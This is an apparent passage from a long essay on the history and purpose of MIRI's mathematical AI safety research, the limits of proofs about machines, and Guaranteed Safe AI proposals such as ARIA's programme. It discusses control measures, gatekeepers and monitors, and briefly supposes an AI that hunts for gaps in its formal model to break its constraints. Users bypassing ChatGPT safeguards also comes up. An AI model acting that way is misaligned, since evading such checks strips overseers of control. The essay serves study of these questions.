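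Muehlhauser gave several other reasons for doing mathematics. He hoped it would help answer strategic questions, such as how close the design of a Friendly AI is to the design of one that would be worse than a machine that turns everything into paperclips. He expected to learn this "from trying to build the systems", not "from a philosopher's chair". Technical work also attracted exceptionally able people, whom he wanted to think about strategy too, and it got more attention from academics than strategy research did.

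The conversation therefore supports all three purposes, and Yudkowsky explained how they fitted together. Friendly AI was the goal, but it was far too large a problem to attack directly, so researchers looked for smaller problems that they could state exactly, such as the off switch. The institute existed to build Friendly AI, but its researchers were working that year on understanding, so someone who heard about only one of these would misunderstand the other.

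### Tools for other people's machines

In 2015 Soares, MIRI's new executive director, told questioners on the EA Forum (where he wrote as So8res) that the old Singularity Institute had made "some obvious mistakes" and that he expected to engage more with mainstream academics. That summer he published *MIRI's Approach*, the institute's fullest defence of its method. It discusses the people who would one day build an AI much more than the possibility of MIRI building one itself.

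Soares explained that MIRI found research problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to do if the challenge were far simpler. It kept a problem if mathematicians could make progress on it at the time, if ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve it, and if nobody could safely leave it to a machine.

His main example was a computer the size of Jupiter with the single goal of making as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, a limited version of AIXI could pursue a numerical reward without examining the inner workings of the programs it considers. A diamond-maker would have to examine them to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count the bonds between them. It would also have to keep the same goal after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even for a computer that large.

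Soares also concluded that testing a smarter-than-human system is "essential, but not sufficient", and that its designers must also understand how it searches for solutions and why the ones it finds should be acceptable. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the circuits it found used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, instead of using the capacitors a human designer would rely on. Bird and Layzell could not have discovered that their method might do this if they had tested it only in a simulation that left out radio waves.

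Soares compared the theory he wanted to probability theory. Researchers on neural networks could have made a lot of progress without probability theory, he wrote, but they would have lacked tools for checking their work. For example, a system that initially gives a possibility zero probability can never learn that it is true, whatever evidence it sees. Someone who knows the theory can look for such zeros, even in a system that only roughly follows the rules of probability. Philosophers and mathematicians had argued themselves into paradoxes about chance for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations, and Soares thought that reasoning about mathematics, or about a world that contains the reasoner, still needed similar foundations.

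Soares wrote that the purpose of a formal solution is to find concepts that programmers will need whatever kind of AI they build, and "is not to run the resulting algorithms". This is the clearest statement of the aim of giving engineers principles they can understand. Earlier in the essay, though, he wrote that any highly reliable AI would probably need some components built from the ground up for safety and transparency. He had moved further from the idea that MIRI would build the AI than from the idea of building from the ground up.

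One commenter thought the essay reflected an old-fashioned desire for exact solutions, and proposed testing the safety of AIs while they were still childlike and breeding from the safest. Soares replied that he did not expect to find "bit-exact solutions" to most of these problems. He apologised and called the interpretation an "understandable reading".

Another commenter made a better objection, that the assumption of unlimited computing power might be creating the diamond problem. A machine with infinite resources can hold one true model of the world, down to the smallest particle, but has to find the diamonds in that model. A real machine would switch between several rough models, so its designers would need to make sure that "carbon" referred to the same thing in each. The commenter expected AI researchers to solve that in their ordinary work, because no general intelligence could function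 without a solution. If so, the diamond problem fails MIRI's own test that ordinary research should be unlikely to solve it.

### Changing what comes first

MIRI's researchers were using simple models to fill basic gaps in their understanding of what good reasoning is. In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy that building AI from theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and he also rejected a reviewer's suggestion that MIRI was pursuing perfect reasoning.

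But Soares did hope to affect the machines. He agreed with his reviewers that, if things went on as they were, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. Unlike them, he thought basic research could change this. He had in mind a shift as large as the one from expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, to deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data. After such a shift, the designers of the first advanced AI might understand its abstract reasoning.

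This is a much larger ambition than clearing up confusion. MIRI would have to produce a theory, and other researchers would have to find that it led to systems at least as capable as the alternatives and adopt it before someone else built advanced AI another way. Soares did not explain how this would happen. He was pessimistic about making a powerful system safe without principled understanding, which is a reason to want the shift but not evidence that a small group of mathematicians could cause it.

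In the same document, Soares wrote that "the whole AI problem" can be thought of as a problem of logical uncertainty. Let $f$ be the function that takes the AI's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the AI takes it. The AI's task is to find an action that makes $f$ large. It needs a theory of logical uncertainty because it can't calculate $f$ exactly, and a theory of decision-making to determine which function $f$ should be, since "if the AI takes that action" can mean several things. Soares concluded that not knowing how to do either properly, even in principle, "strikes me as worrying". A reader could easily take the passage as a blueprint instead, and conclude that MIRI meant to finish both theories and join them together.

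Yudkowsky's email in the appendix suggests that the mathematics was not meant as a blueprint for an AI. He wrote that if MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, the researchers were still "flailing around" and grasping at complicated results to improve their understanding a little. By this standard, an intricate theorem in a MIRI paper shows that the researchers are confused about something, and it is one of the least likely parts of the work to end up in a real AI.

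### Four arguments for the same work

In 2022, even people who followed the subject closely were still unsure how the mathematics was supposed to make AI safer. Rice and Manheim reviewed papers and online discussions, consulted experts, and found four different arguments for the research on highly reliable agent design. Some proponents had used more than one, or had not made clear which they meant.

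#### Incidental utility

The most modest argument is that the research teaches us something relevant to safety, whether or not it matters more than other safety research. For example, Wei Dai, an independent researcher, argued that decision theory can reveal how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. The off-switch formula is a good illustration, since its weaknesses were found on paper.

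The objection is that the research may also help people build more powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe. Dai himself cited this as a reason he gave up work on decision theory. Rice and Manheim give no reply from MIRI, but the 2013 discussion of secrecy suggests its leaders took the danger seriously. The argument also gives a funder little guidance, because many kinds of research are somewhat useful.

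#### Deconfusion

"Deconfusion" is MIRI's word for making a subject clear enough to think about. People were once deeply confused about infinity and electromagnetism, and then worked out how to reason about them. MIRI argued that people could do the same for agency and reasoning, and had little hope of making advanced AI safe until they did. Yudkowsky compared going ahead without such understanding to building a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus or discovered the laws of motion.

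The argument does not require a finished theory. Demski wrote in 2018 that he did not believe there was a "true rationality out there in the world" to discover. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and safety work seemed "fairly hopeless" while he was. Soares had written in 2017 that he expected the benefits to be general. For instance, a basic understanding of how to reason about actions one does not take might make it easier to deal with deception, unstable goals and problems nobody had yet noticed.

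Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected that MIRI's approach might not be the best way to become less confused, because work on machine learning or in cognitive psychology could also help. Rohin Shah went further, objecting that if the research produces only a loose theory, getting from it to a safe system takes many inferences, each of which may fail. In Rice and Manheim's survey, Soares's point about general benefits comes closest to an answer, but it mostly restates the hope that the research will help. To answer Shah, someone would have to trace one clarified concept to a decision that an engineer would make differently because of it.

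#### Precise specification

On this argument, the research should produce a theory precise enough for people to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it thinks. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if others can build further theory or engineering on it, as they can with much of physics. An imprecise theory is more like a helpful analogy, which may be a good guide to the case at hand but can't support further work.

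Demski said in 2020 he expected that "at some point we will be able to build agents from the ground up", although he did not necessarily claim to be working towards it. Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to deriving an AI from theory. It differs from the usual picture in that the builders could also learn enough from the theory to check a system and explain its faults.

There are two main objections. The first is that no such theory exists. Jessica Taylor's 2017 summary of Christiano's views included the intuition that good reasoning may be "messy" in its details, and Shah expected MIRI's theories to remain too imprecise to build on. The second is that a precise theory might not help. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, noted that AIXI is exact but does not seem to have been applicable to real systems. He thought that using such a theory in a practical AI might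 take too many resources. The theory will also come too late if somebody builds advanced AI before it is ready.

Soares had answered the complaint about messiness in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*. He wrote that designers of expert systems in the 1970s could also have said the world was too complicated for anything but special rules, and they would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge as networks of probabilities, which replaced a class of improvised methods. The commenter who had proposed breeding safe AIs replied that Pearl's networks had taken over in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Expert systems had survived for decades in robotics, vision and speech recognition, until neural networks displaced them in most fields. Soares's example shows that a problem can look messy because nobody has yet found the principle behind it.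 But the method that prevails in practice need not be the one with the clearest principles, as the reply shows, and this matters more for someone who hopes to change what kind of AI is built first.

#### Prediction

The most demanding argument asks for a theory that can take any agent and say roughly what it will do, even if the agent is a neural network whose workings nobody can read. Demski was the first to distinguish this from building an agent. Rice and Manheim express the difference in logical notation. Let $P(x)$ mean "we can understand and predict what the AI system $x$ will do". Precise specification then needs

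$$\exists x\; P(x)$$

which says that there is at least one such system. Prediction needs

$$\forall x\; P(x)$$

which says it of every system. In the first case people can choose a design that suits the theory, whereas in the second the theory has to cope with whatever anyone builds.

John Wentworth, an independent safety researcher, said he was working towards a theory of this sort and compared it to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate how a gas behaves from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but in practice they need statistical mechanics, which picks out a few quantities that matter, such as temperature. A theory of agents might likewise pick out what matters about a neural network without following every calculation inside it.

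The objections to precise specification apply even more strongly here, because the theory has to do more. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had made this argument, although some critics seemed to attribute it to them. That may be slightly too generous to MIRI. Soares wrote in 2015 that the programme aimed to provide tools for inspecting smarter-than-human search processes before anyone deployed them, and that the results should be useful however people designed the machines. He did not promise to predict every system, but critics had some basis for thinking he was aiming at something like that.

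An objection to one of the four arguments may not affect the others. If good reasoning is irreducibly messy, nobody will find a theory precise enough to build an agent or predict an arbitrary agent's behavior, but people could still become less confused. If imprecise theories are no use to engineers, deconfusion fails as a reason for putting this research first, but a precise theory might still succeed. Critics and defenders who had different arguments in mind could therefore both be right and still disagree.

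### How the authors put it later

In its later accounts, MIRI mostly described the purpose of the mathematics as understanding. In a 2018 MIRI blog post, Soares wrote that the institute's goal "for many years" had been to "resolve enough fundamental confusions" for humanity to think clearly about the risks before the technology became catastrophic. Rob Bensinger, who handled much of the institute's communication, told Rice and Manheim in 2021 that the research aimed at a "deeper, more general, and less brittle understanding of intelligence and optimization".

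Both are fair descriptions of what Soares had been writing since 2015, but they are less accurate about earlier years. In 2001 the institute's founder was publishing a design for an AI, and in October 2013 he still described the mission as building one. People who based their idea of MIRI on those statements had reason to, but by 2016 that idea was out of date.

In its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute turned from research, previously its main hope, towards policy and public outreach. One reader who welcomed the change agreed that technical work was very unlikely to make AI safe quickly enough, and concluded that people would have to slow AI development. Demski continued to work on the older questions. His 2025 paper with Hsia and Rapoport is about when an agent can trust its successors, the problem Yudkowsky had chosen in 2013 because it was crisp.

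## What can a mathematical proof guarantee about a machine?

A mathematical proof applies to a description of a machine. If the description is accurate and the proof contains no mistake, the machine will behave as the theorem states. But no proof can show that the description is accurate, because that depends on wiring, weather and what people do.

MIRI itself held this view. In October 2013, the month of the conversation with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, Muehlhauser set it out in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He took his main examples from cryptography, where sellers sometimes advertise an encryption method as "provably secure".

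### Rabin's proof and its limits

Michael Rabin published one of the earliest such methods in 1979. In the simplest version, someone who wants to receive secret messages multiplies two large prime numbers, publishes the product $n$ and keeps the primes secret. A sender writes the message as a number, squares it, divides by $n$ and sends the remainder. To read the message, the receiver has to find a number whose square leaves that remainder. This is easy for anyone who knows the two primes. Rabin proved that nobody else can do it efficiently unless they can also factor $n$ into the two primes.

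His proof shows how to turn any code-breaking device into a factoring device. Suppose $n$ is 77, which is 7 × 11 and far too small for real use. The device's owner picks a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and the owner feeds 23 into the device. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. Nothing in the input shows which one the owner picked, so on average the device returns 32 or 45 half the time. If it returns 45, the owner subtracts 10 to get 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes. (An answer of 32 reveals the other prime. After a 10 or a 67, the owner tries again with a new number.)

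Breaking the code is therefore at least as hard as factoring. But as Muehlhauser pointed out, cryptographers only assume that factoring is hard, and nobody has proved it.

Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA encryption system, soon found another weakness. An attacker who can trick the receiver into decrypting a chosen number doesn't need a code-breaking device, because the receiver does the same job. The attacker sends 23, gets back 45 and works out the primes using the method in Rabin's proof. Rabin's theorem was still true, but it did not cover attackers who could do this.

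### Four gaps between a proof and the world

A proof may rest on a false assumption, as Rabin's would if factoring turned out to be easy. The mathematician Richard Hamming once checked a calculation of the chance that an atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He told the man who brought it that the arithmetic was apparently correct, but that he did not know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The man replied that he wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* reprints the story.

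A proof may also establish the wrong thing because the specification leaves out something important. Rivest's attack exploited such an omission, and so did one by Daniel Bleichenbacher, who showed in 1998 how to break an early version of RSA by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Muehlhauser thought "friendliness" would be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and humans are "notoriously bad at philosophy".

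The machine may do things that the proof ignores. Attackers can sometimes break encryption by measuring the power a computer uses and the radiation it gives off as it decrypts a message. Omohundro (2013), in *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, added that a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory. He also recalled that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described a doctored compiler. A compiler is the program that translates source code into machine instructions. Thompson's would put a secret entrance into Unix and would put the same trick into any new compiler it translated, although the source code of both programs looked innocent. The entrance would still be there even if someone proved the source code correct.

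Finally, the proof may contain an error. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature method called OMS, with a proof of its security. Two years later, Hwang and colleagues showed that it was easy to break. A four-page proof in the original paper contained a mistake that nobody had noticed. Such mistakes are common in mathematics, but they usually do less harm. According to Hamming, Ralph Boas said while editing *Mathematical Reviews* that most of the new results were true but the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". With OMS, the result was false too. Software that checks every step makes such errors much rarer, but it cannot detect that a theorem is about the wrong thing.

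Proofs are still worth having. In a 2005 comment that Muehlhauser quotes, Yudkowsky explained that their critical property is that, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In ordinary engineering, by contrast, each extra part is another thing that can fail. He didn't consider certainty the critical property, because the axioms might be inconsistent and no one can prove otherwise.

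Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message by saying that a Friendly AI with a proof of correctness "might work" and that one without "definitely won't work". His article supports the first claim but gives no reason to think that every unproved system must fail, and people rely on unproved machines all the time. He also did not expect that a whole AI would need verification, and suggested that a proof might cover only its top layer of control.

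### A verified system under attack

Formal verification has had real successes. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for a British research programme, cites HACMS, a project of the American military research agency DARPA. HACMS used formally verified components such as seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). The components withstood sustained attempts to break into working systems, including a manned helicopter. These attacks usefully supplemented the proofs by testing their assumptions about the hardware and the attackers.

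Engineers can say exactly what a microkernel should do, yet verifying the seL4 microkernel took what *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls "gargantuan effort". Ammann notes that the effort of proof has scaled badly with system size.

### Proof as the main route to safety

Some researchers have proposed proof as the main way to control advanced AI. In 2013 Omohundro called it the best technique available for guaranteeing safety. He proposed starting with narrow constraints, such as a proof that a system runs only on specified hardware and reliably shuts down in specified conditions. But he warned that an AI motivated to break its constraints would look for situations where the formal model is wrong. He therefore wanted designers to choose goals that made the AI "want" to obey, as well as prove the constraints. His plan still requires solving much of the problem of giving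 an AI good goals.

Ten years later, Tegmark and Omohundro described proof as "the only path" to controllable AI. In their plan, people would write the safety requirements with AI's help. AI systems would then write programs, each with a proof that it meets the requirements, and secure hardware would run only programs with valid proofs. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one may take enormous effort, and they cited a checker only 300 lines long. People could therefore use a proof from an AI they did not trust. They imagined such checks at every stage of a terrorist plot to spread an artificial virus, from the AI that designs the virus to the drones that release it.

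Their argument that only proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorem), under which every statement that is true in all models of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. From this, and the fact that a computer has a finite number of states, they concluded that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful enough AI may well find it.

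If no proof exists that a completely specified digital machine has a certain property, then the machine lacks that property, because checking every possible state would settle the question. In practice, a proof may exist that nobody has found, or that is too long for any computer to write down, so the lack of a known proof does not reveal a flaw. And if the property concerns human beings or living cells, the axioms will describe them incompletely. Even if no proof exists, it then follows only that the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, which may not be the real one.

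### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the general approach its name. Their co-authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and two leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argued that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, since OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT over several months and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. In their scheme, a guarantee has three parts:

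- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing how far the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a delivery robot can always stop within one second and travels at most 2 metres while stopping. Nobody in the building moves faster than 3 metres per second, and the robot's sensors detect anyone who comes within 6 metres. These assumptions are the world model. The specification is that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 6 metres, the verifier can prove with one line of arithmetic that it meets the specification. Before the robot stops, it travels at most 2 metres and the person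 at most 3, so they cannot close the 6-metre gap.

The arithmetic is right, but a wet floor, a cyclist, or someone stepping out of a doorway 2 metres ahead would make the world model wrong. The specification also allows the robot to park in front of a fire exit.

The robot's world model doesn't predict where anyone will walk, only how fast they can go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this way of describing people, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would be an advanced AI in its own right. They would also include uncertainty about the model. If it has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, then a system proved safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

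$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error per step, the guarantee is about 90% for a thousand steps but only about 14% for twenty thousand.

The AI itself can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its behavior passes the verifier's checks. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. The highest-ranked specification would encode everything people might want in every situation. Nobody knows how to write such a specification, and they do not require it. They accept hand-written rules for limited purposes.

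### Objections and replies

Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one kind of proposal required something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and quantum chemistry as well.

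Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They replied that the guarantee can allow for uncertainty in the model, and that any approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argued that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate enough models must be possible. But an AI might have an accurate model that no human could read, which weakens this last reply because Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to audit the model. They concede that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

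One way to avoid modelling the biology is to prove a weaker claim. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless to people would require a model of the human body, but proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence missing from an approved list requires only a model of the synthesiser. Biologists would still have to decide, without proof, which sequences belong on the list.

This doesn't work as well for threats to the human mind. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could write a sound mathematical description of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Engineers can set a safe upper limit on how fast people run, but nobody knows the corresponding limit on what a clever machine could talk people into. If the model allows for people doing anything, almost no conversation will count as safe, but a more restrictive model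 may be wrong. None of the replies solves this problem.

Critics also accused the programme of promising too much. Dickson wrote that its advocates believed they could "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who has since joined the British programme's staff, replied that the approach needs only a measurable limit on the probability of harm. He is right about the 2024 paper, but *Provably safe systems* comes closer to what Dickson described, because it repeatedly claims that an AI cannot do what is provably impossible.

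Even with a guarantee, it makes sense to monitor an AI in use, though another commenter on Ammann's reply thought this would be pointless. The guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate, and the monitor is there to detect when it no longer is. A monitor in the robot's building, for example, could check for wet floors.

Hatfield-Dodds broadly favoured using AI to write verified software, but he did not accept it as a substitute for other safety work, and he expected general-purpose AI to outcompete verified tools. Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that costs would fall, because checking each new system should be cheap once good specifications and methods exist. That may well happen for software, but it is less likely for an AI that gives advice on any subject, since every new use could need a new world model.

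### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is under way in Britain through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple (2023) set out the reasons for ARIA's work on the subject in *Mathematics for Safe AI*. He acknowledged that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, but thought people could use such an AI to develop specifications and then solutions that a verifier could certify.

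The resulting programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. It has £59 million in funding, according to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

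By May 2026 ARIA had largely given up on the gatekeeper part of the plan. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA said events had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof, and cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. The first-round projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, but the main application is now cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

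This brought the programme closer to what its critics already accepted. One commenter who doubted most of the original plan had said software security was the part worth keeping. But ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and did not say the critics had been right about world models.

In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research areas and moved the programme into a broader area, described in ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. According to a note added to *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the change affected no active funding and the old remit continues in full. The earlier changes of plan matter more to the question of whether proof can make AI safe.

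The programme still expects AI to remove the labour of writing proofs, which was the main obstacle in the seL4 era. Ammann cites a test in which an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line program that might have taken a human engineer between 2 and 17 weeks. She writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to check carefully. Muehlhauser's worry about specifications therefore remains even if proofs become easy to produce and free of errors.

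### Certificates and theorems

MIRI's theorems of 2013 to 2017 were not certificates of this kind. The seL4 proof is about one program, which engineers then installed in real vehicles, whereas the theorems in *Logical Induction* are about every reasoner that meets a definition, and nobody could use them to certify a given machine as safe. The HOL reflection software ran on ordinary computers, but it proved only what would follow if a certain proof existed.

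*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove that an advanced AI would never stray far from its original goal, except by designing "a fictitious AGI" that needed infeasible amounts of computing. MIRI's researchers deliberately studied such machines. Dalrymple and colleagues cite *Corrigibility* and Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruption as attempts to write conditions that make an AI safer without guaranteeing its safety. Their verifier would have nothing to check without such a condition.

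## How was the work misread, and why?

Critics have said that MIRI's researchers meant to derive an AI from pure theory, prove it safe with certainty, have it think by proving theorems, run the impractical algorithms in their papers, and do all this without experiments. Some critics misread the work. Others correctly described views the institute had once held, and still others understood the work well but thought it would fail. One way to identify a misreading is to check whether the critic attributed to the researchers a claim they had denied.

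Nobody has measured how common any of these readings was. The documented cases come from reviewers and people who argued on internet forums, and both groups probably knew more about the institute than most readers.

### A perfect theory, then a machine

In early 2013, shortly before the Singularity Institute took the name MIRI, two critics summed up its plan on a forum. The institute would "develop the perfect theory" and then turn it into a safe, working AGI before anyone else built one. They expected it to fail at the second step because, although hardly anyone else was working on the theory of Friendly AI, the institute had no lead in building AGI, and a team willing to use imperfect methods would finish first. They also thought that any working machine based on the theory would have to differ greatly from it, as the toy programs derived from AIXI had differed from AIXI. They wanted the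 institute to work on stopgap safety measures too, for the messy systems that others were likely to build.

The critics were right about the plan, although "perfect" was their own word. People at the institute had told them that its design would have a decisive advantage, because nobody could add safety to an AI afterwards. In the same debate, a member of the institute replied that its design probably would not have a lead, but that "we can try, though", and that the institute could also try to influence whoever led the field in 10 to 40 years. The institute had published an AI design in 2001, and Yudkowsky still described its mission as building a Friendly AI that October.

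The same reading was much less fair after July 2015, when MIRI published an essay on its approach. MIRI said its results should help make AI safer whatever the architecture, and even thought it "quite plausible" that the first superintelligent systems would not be human-designed software.

In a forum debate from around 2015 about whether the brain is a general learning machine, one participant gave a stronger version of this misreading, taking MIRI to believe that AI had to be a branch of mathematics. Another replied that someone can expect powerful AI to come from quite unmathematical methods and still think mathematics is the least useless tool for making it safe. Yudkowsky had already taken a position of this kind in 2013. He said he did not know how to make a "self-modifying heuristic soup" friendly, and he would have had no reason to worry about one if he had thought that only mathematicians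 could build an AI.

A third participant disagreed with MIRI without misdescribing it, and argued from the history of flight. By 1900 people had known the basic mathematics of lift and drag for almost a century, but they still needed a light enough engine and a way to steer. The Wright brothers solved the steering problem by watching how birds bank to turn and copying the way they twist the trailing edges of their wings. The participant concluded that AGI, like nearly all technology, would come from steady experimental engineering. But the Wrights started with almost a century of theory, and MIRI's complaint was that AI safety had no comparable theory.

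### Certainty

The two critics of 2013 also compared the odds. If the institute had only a 10% chance of achieving 100% safety, they preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety. Multiplying the numbers gives 16% for their strategy and 10% for the institute's. They added that there was no such thing as 100% safety and that a proof of friendliness might be wrong, so they understood the limits of proof but thought the institute was ignoring those limits.

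Yudkowsky answered that Friendly AI was not "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He had also written in 2005 that certainty was not the main attraction of proof, so on this point the critics misread him. A research assistant in cryptography agreed, saying that no professional cryptographer hopes for perfect safety either.

Yudkowsky also rejected the 40%. He said he had seen many ideas that their inventors would have given a 40% chance but that he knew had none. He reasoned that an AI might rewrite itself a great many times, with a separate risk to its goals each time. For the goals to have a 40% chance of surviving a billion changes, the risk from each must be less than one in a billion, and nobody reaches that standard with a method that merely seems promising. For the same chance over ten changes, the risk from each can be almost 9%. Christiano later suggested counting improvements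 in tens. The dispute is therefore largely about how many risky changes an AI would make and whether their risks are independent, and it doesn't require either side to believe in perfect safety.

They also disagreed about how fast AI would improve itself. The critics accepted that stopgap measures would be useless if the first AGI were bound to improve itself explosively, but they doubted that it was. Another commenter replied that a slow start would not help much, because people can't debug a poorly understood AI without an accurate account of what it is supposed to do.

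Yudkowsky saw some use for imperfect precautions. When a commenter proposed many fallible layers of defence, he agreed that alarms could halt an AI that started to behave suspiciously, but called these "fallback strategies rather than core strategies". He thought an alarm gave people a chance to abandon a bad design in time, but that it was dangerous to patch the AI after each alarm and declare it back on track. His position was strict, but someone who expected a proof to settle everything would have seen no use for alarms at all.

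In 2016 one of Open Philanthropy's advisers described the condition in *Inductive Coherence* as an attempt to capture "eventually perfect reasoning". The adviser argued that a reasoner could miss a whole class of patterns and still be safe if it knew how uncertain it was, and that a reasoner that met the condition might be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. Soares denied that MIRI was aiming for perfection. He was entitled to correct the guess about motives, but the objection was sound, and it also applies to *Logical Induction*.

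### An AI that proves theorems

Another adviser wrote in the same year that MIRI was worried about a powerful AI that "reasons in a very logical way" and works by proving theorems, and that MIRI hoped the problem would shed light on other kinds of agents. Soares called this account more or less consistent with his views, though he would have put the emphasis elsewhere. The adviser's second point is close to what Soares said himself. He objected more to the claim, in a review of the same paper, that MIRI believed robust reasoning would be "meaningfully analogous to logical reasoning". He wrote that the systems he had in mind did not need to resemble theorem provers any more than humans do.

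The advisers were reviewing *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, and Fallenstein, who co-wrote it, had held something like the view they described three years earlier. She discussed the work in MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). In a later exchange with Steinhardt, she referred back to that interview and said that a real Friendly AI would probably use "(something very much like) formal proofs" for most of its changes to itself. Yudkowsky also said in October 2013 that the core of self-modification would be like theorem-proving. Neither of them thought that an AI would reason about the whole world in this way, and readers who attributed that view to them were mistaken. But it was fair to say that MIRI expected proofs at the core of the machine, because two of its leading researchers had said so.

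Steinhardt's exchange with Fallenstein began with a misunderstanding and ended with a real disagreement. Steinhardt proposed that an AI should accept only changes to itself that it can check. It could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, write down which groups can lead to which, and then apply existing methods for checking software. No method can check every program, but this did not worry him because the AI could stick to changes that are easy to check.

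Fallenstein replied that MIRI's argument had nothing to do with that well-known limit. She was thinking of a long line of AIs, each designing the next. The first one cannot understand the design of the millionth, so it has to rely on a general argument that each AI builds only safe successors, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that argument. Steinhardt had answered an argument that MIRI did not make, though Fallenstein acknowledged that MIRI might not have explained itself clearly enough.

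Steinhardt's main objection, which did not depend on the mistake, was that it seemed implausible for human reasoning to run into Löb's obstacle. He had seen no concrete example from MIRI of this happening in practice, and all the examples he knew from his own work on AI and verification pointed the other way. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but she did not think it was reliable enough for the job. If a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tried to make billions of changes to itself using careful human judgement, she expected it to lose its values, break down, or give up on most of the changes. She then summed up his view as the belief that some other form of reasoning, more like a human's and not subject to Löb's theorem, could be safe enough, and he said this was essentially right. By then they agreed about what MIRI was claiming, and their remaining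 disagreement was over whether it was true.

### Algorithms that nobody meant to run

An external reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* complained in 2016 that an algorithm that works through every possible proof takes exponential time, and that the list would "quickly explode" before it gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals of inductive reasoning cannot run on any computer, so he considered an algorithm with a "doubly exponential" running time, which grows roughly like $2^{2^n}$, to be progress because it was computable. MIRI had written a year earlier that the purpose of a formal solution was "not to run the resulting algorithms". The reviewer never said that anyone planned to run this one, but criticized it for failing at something *Inductive Coherence* did not attempt. Journalists made a cruder mistake in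 2016 when they reported a theorem about interrupting certain learning algorithms as if it provided a general off switch.

A participant in the debate about the brain had a better argument, which was that ideal rationality is uncomputable, so results about it are "never directly applicable to any buildable AI". Another participant pointed out that computer scientists often study machines with unlimited memory, or machines that can do arithmetic on numbers of any size in one step, and still learn things that help with ordinary software. MIRI might be studying ideal reasoners for the same kind of insight.

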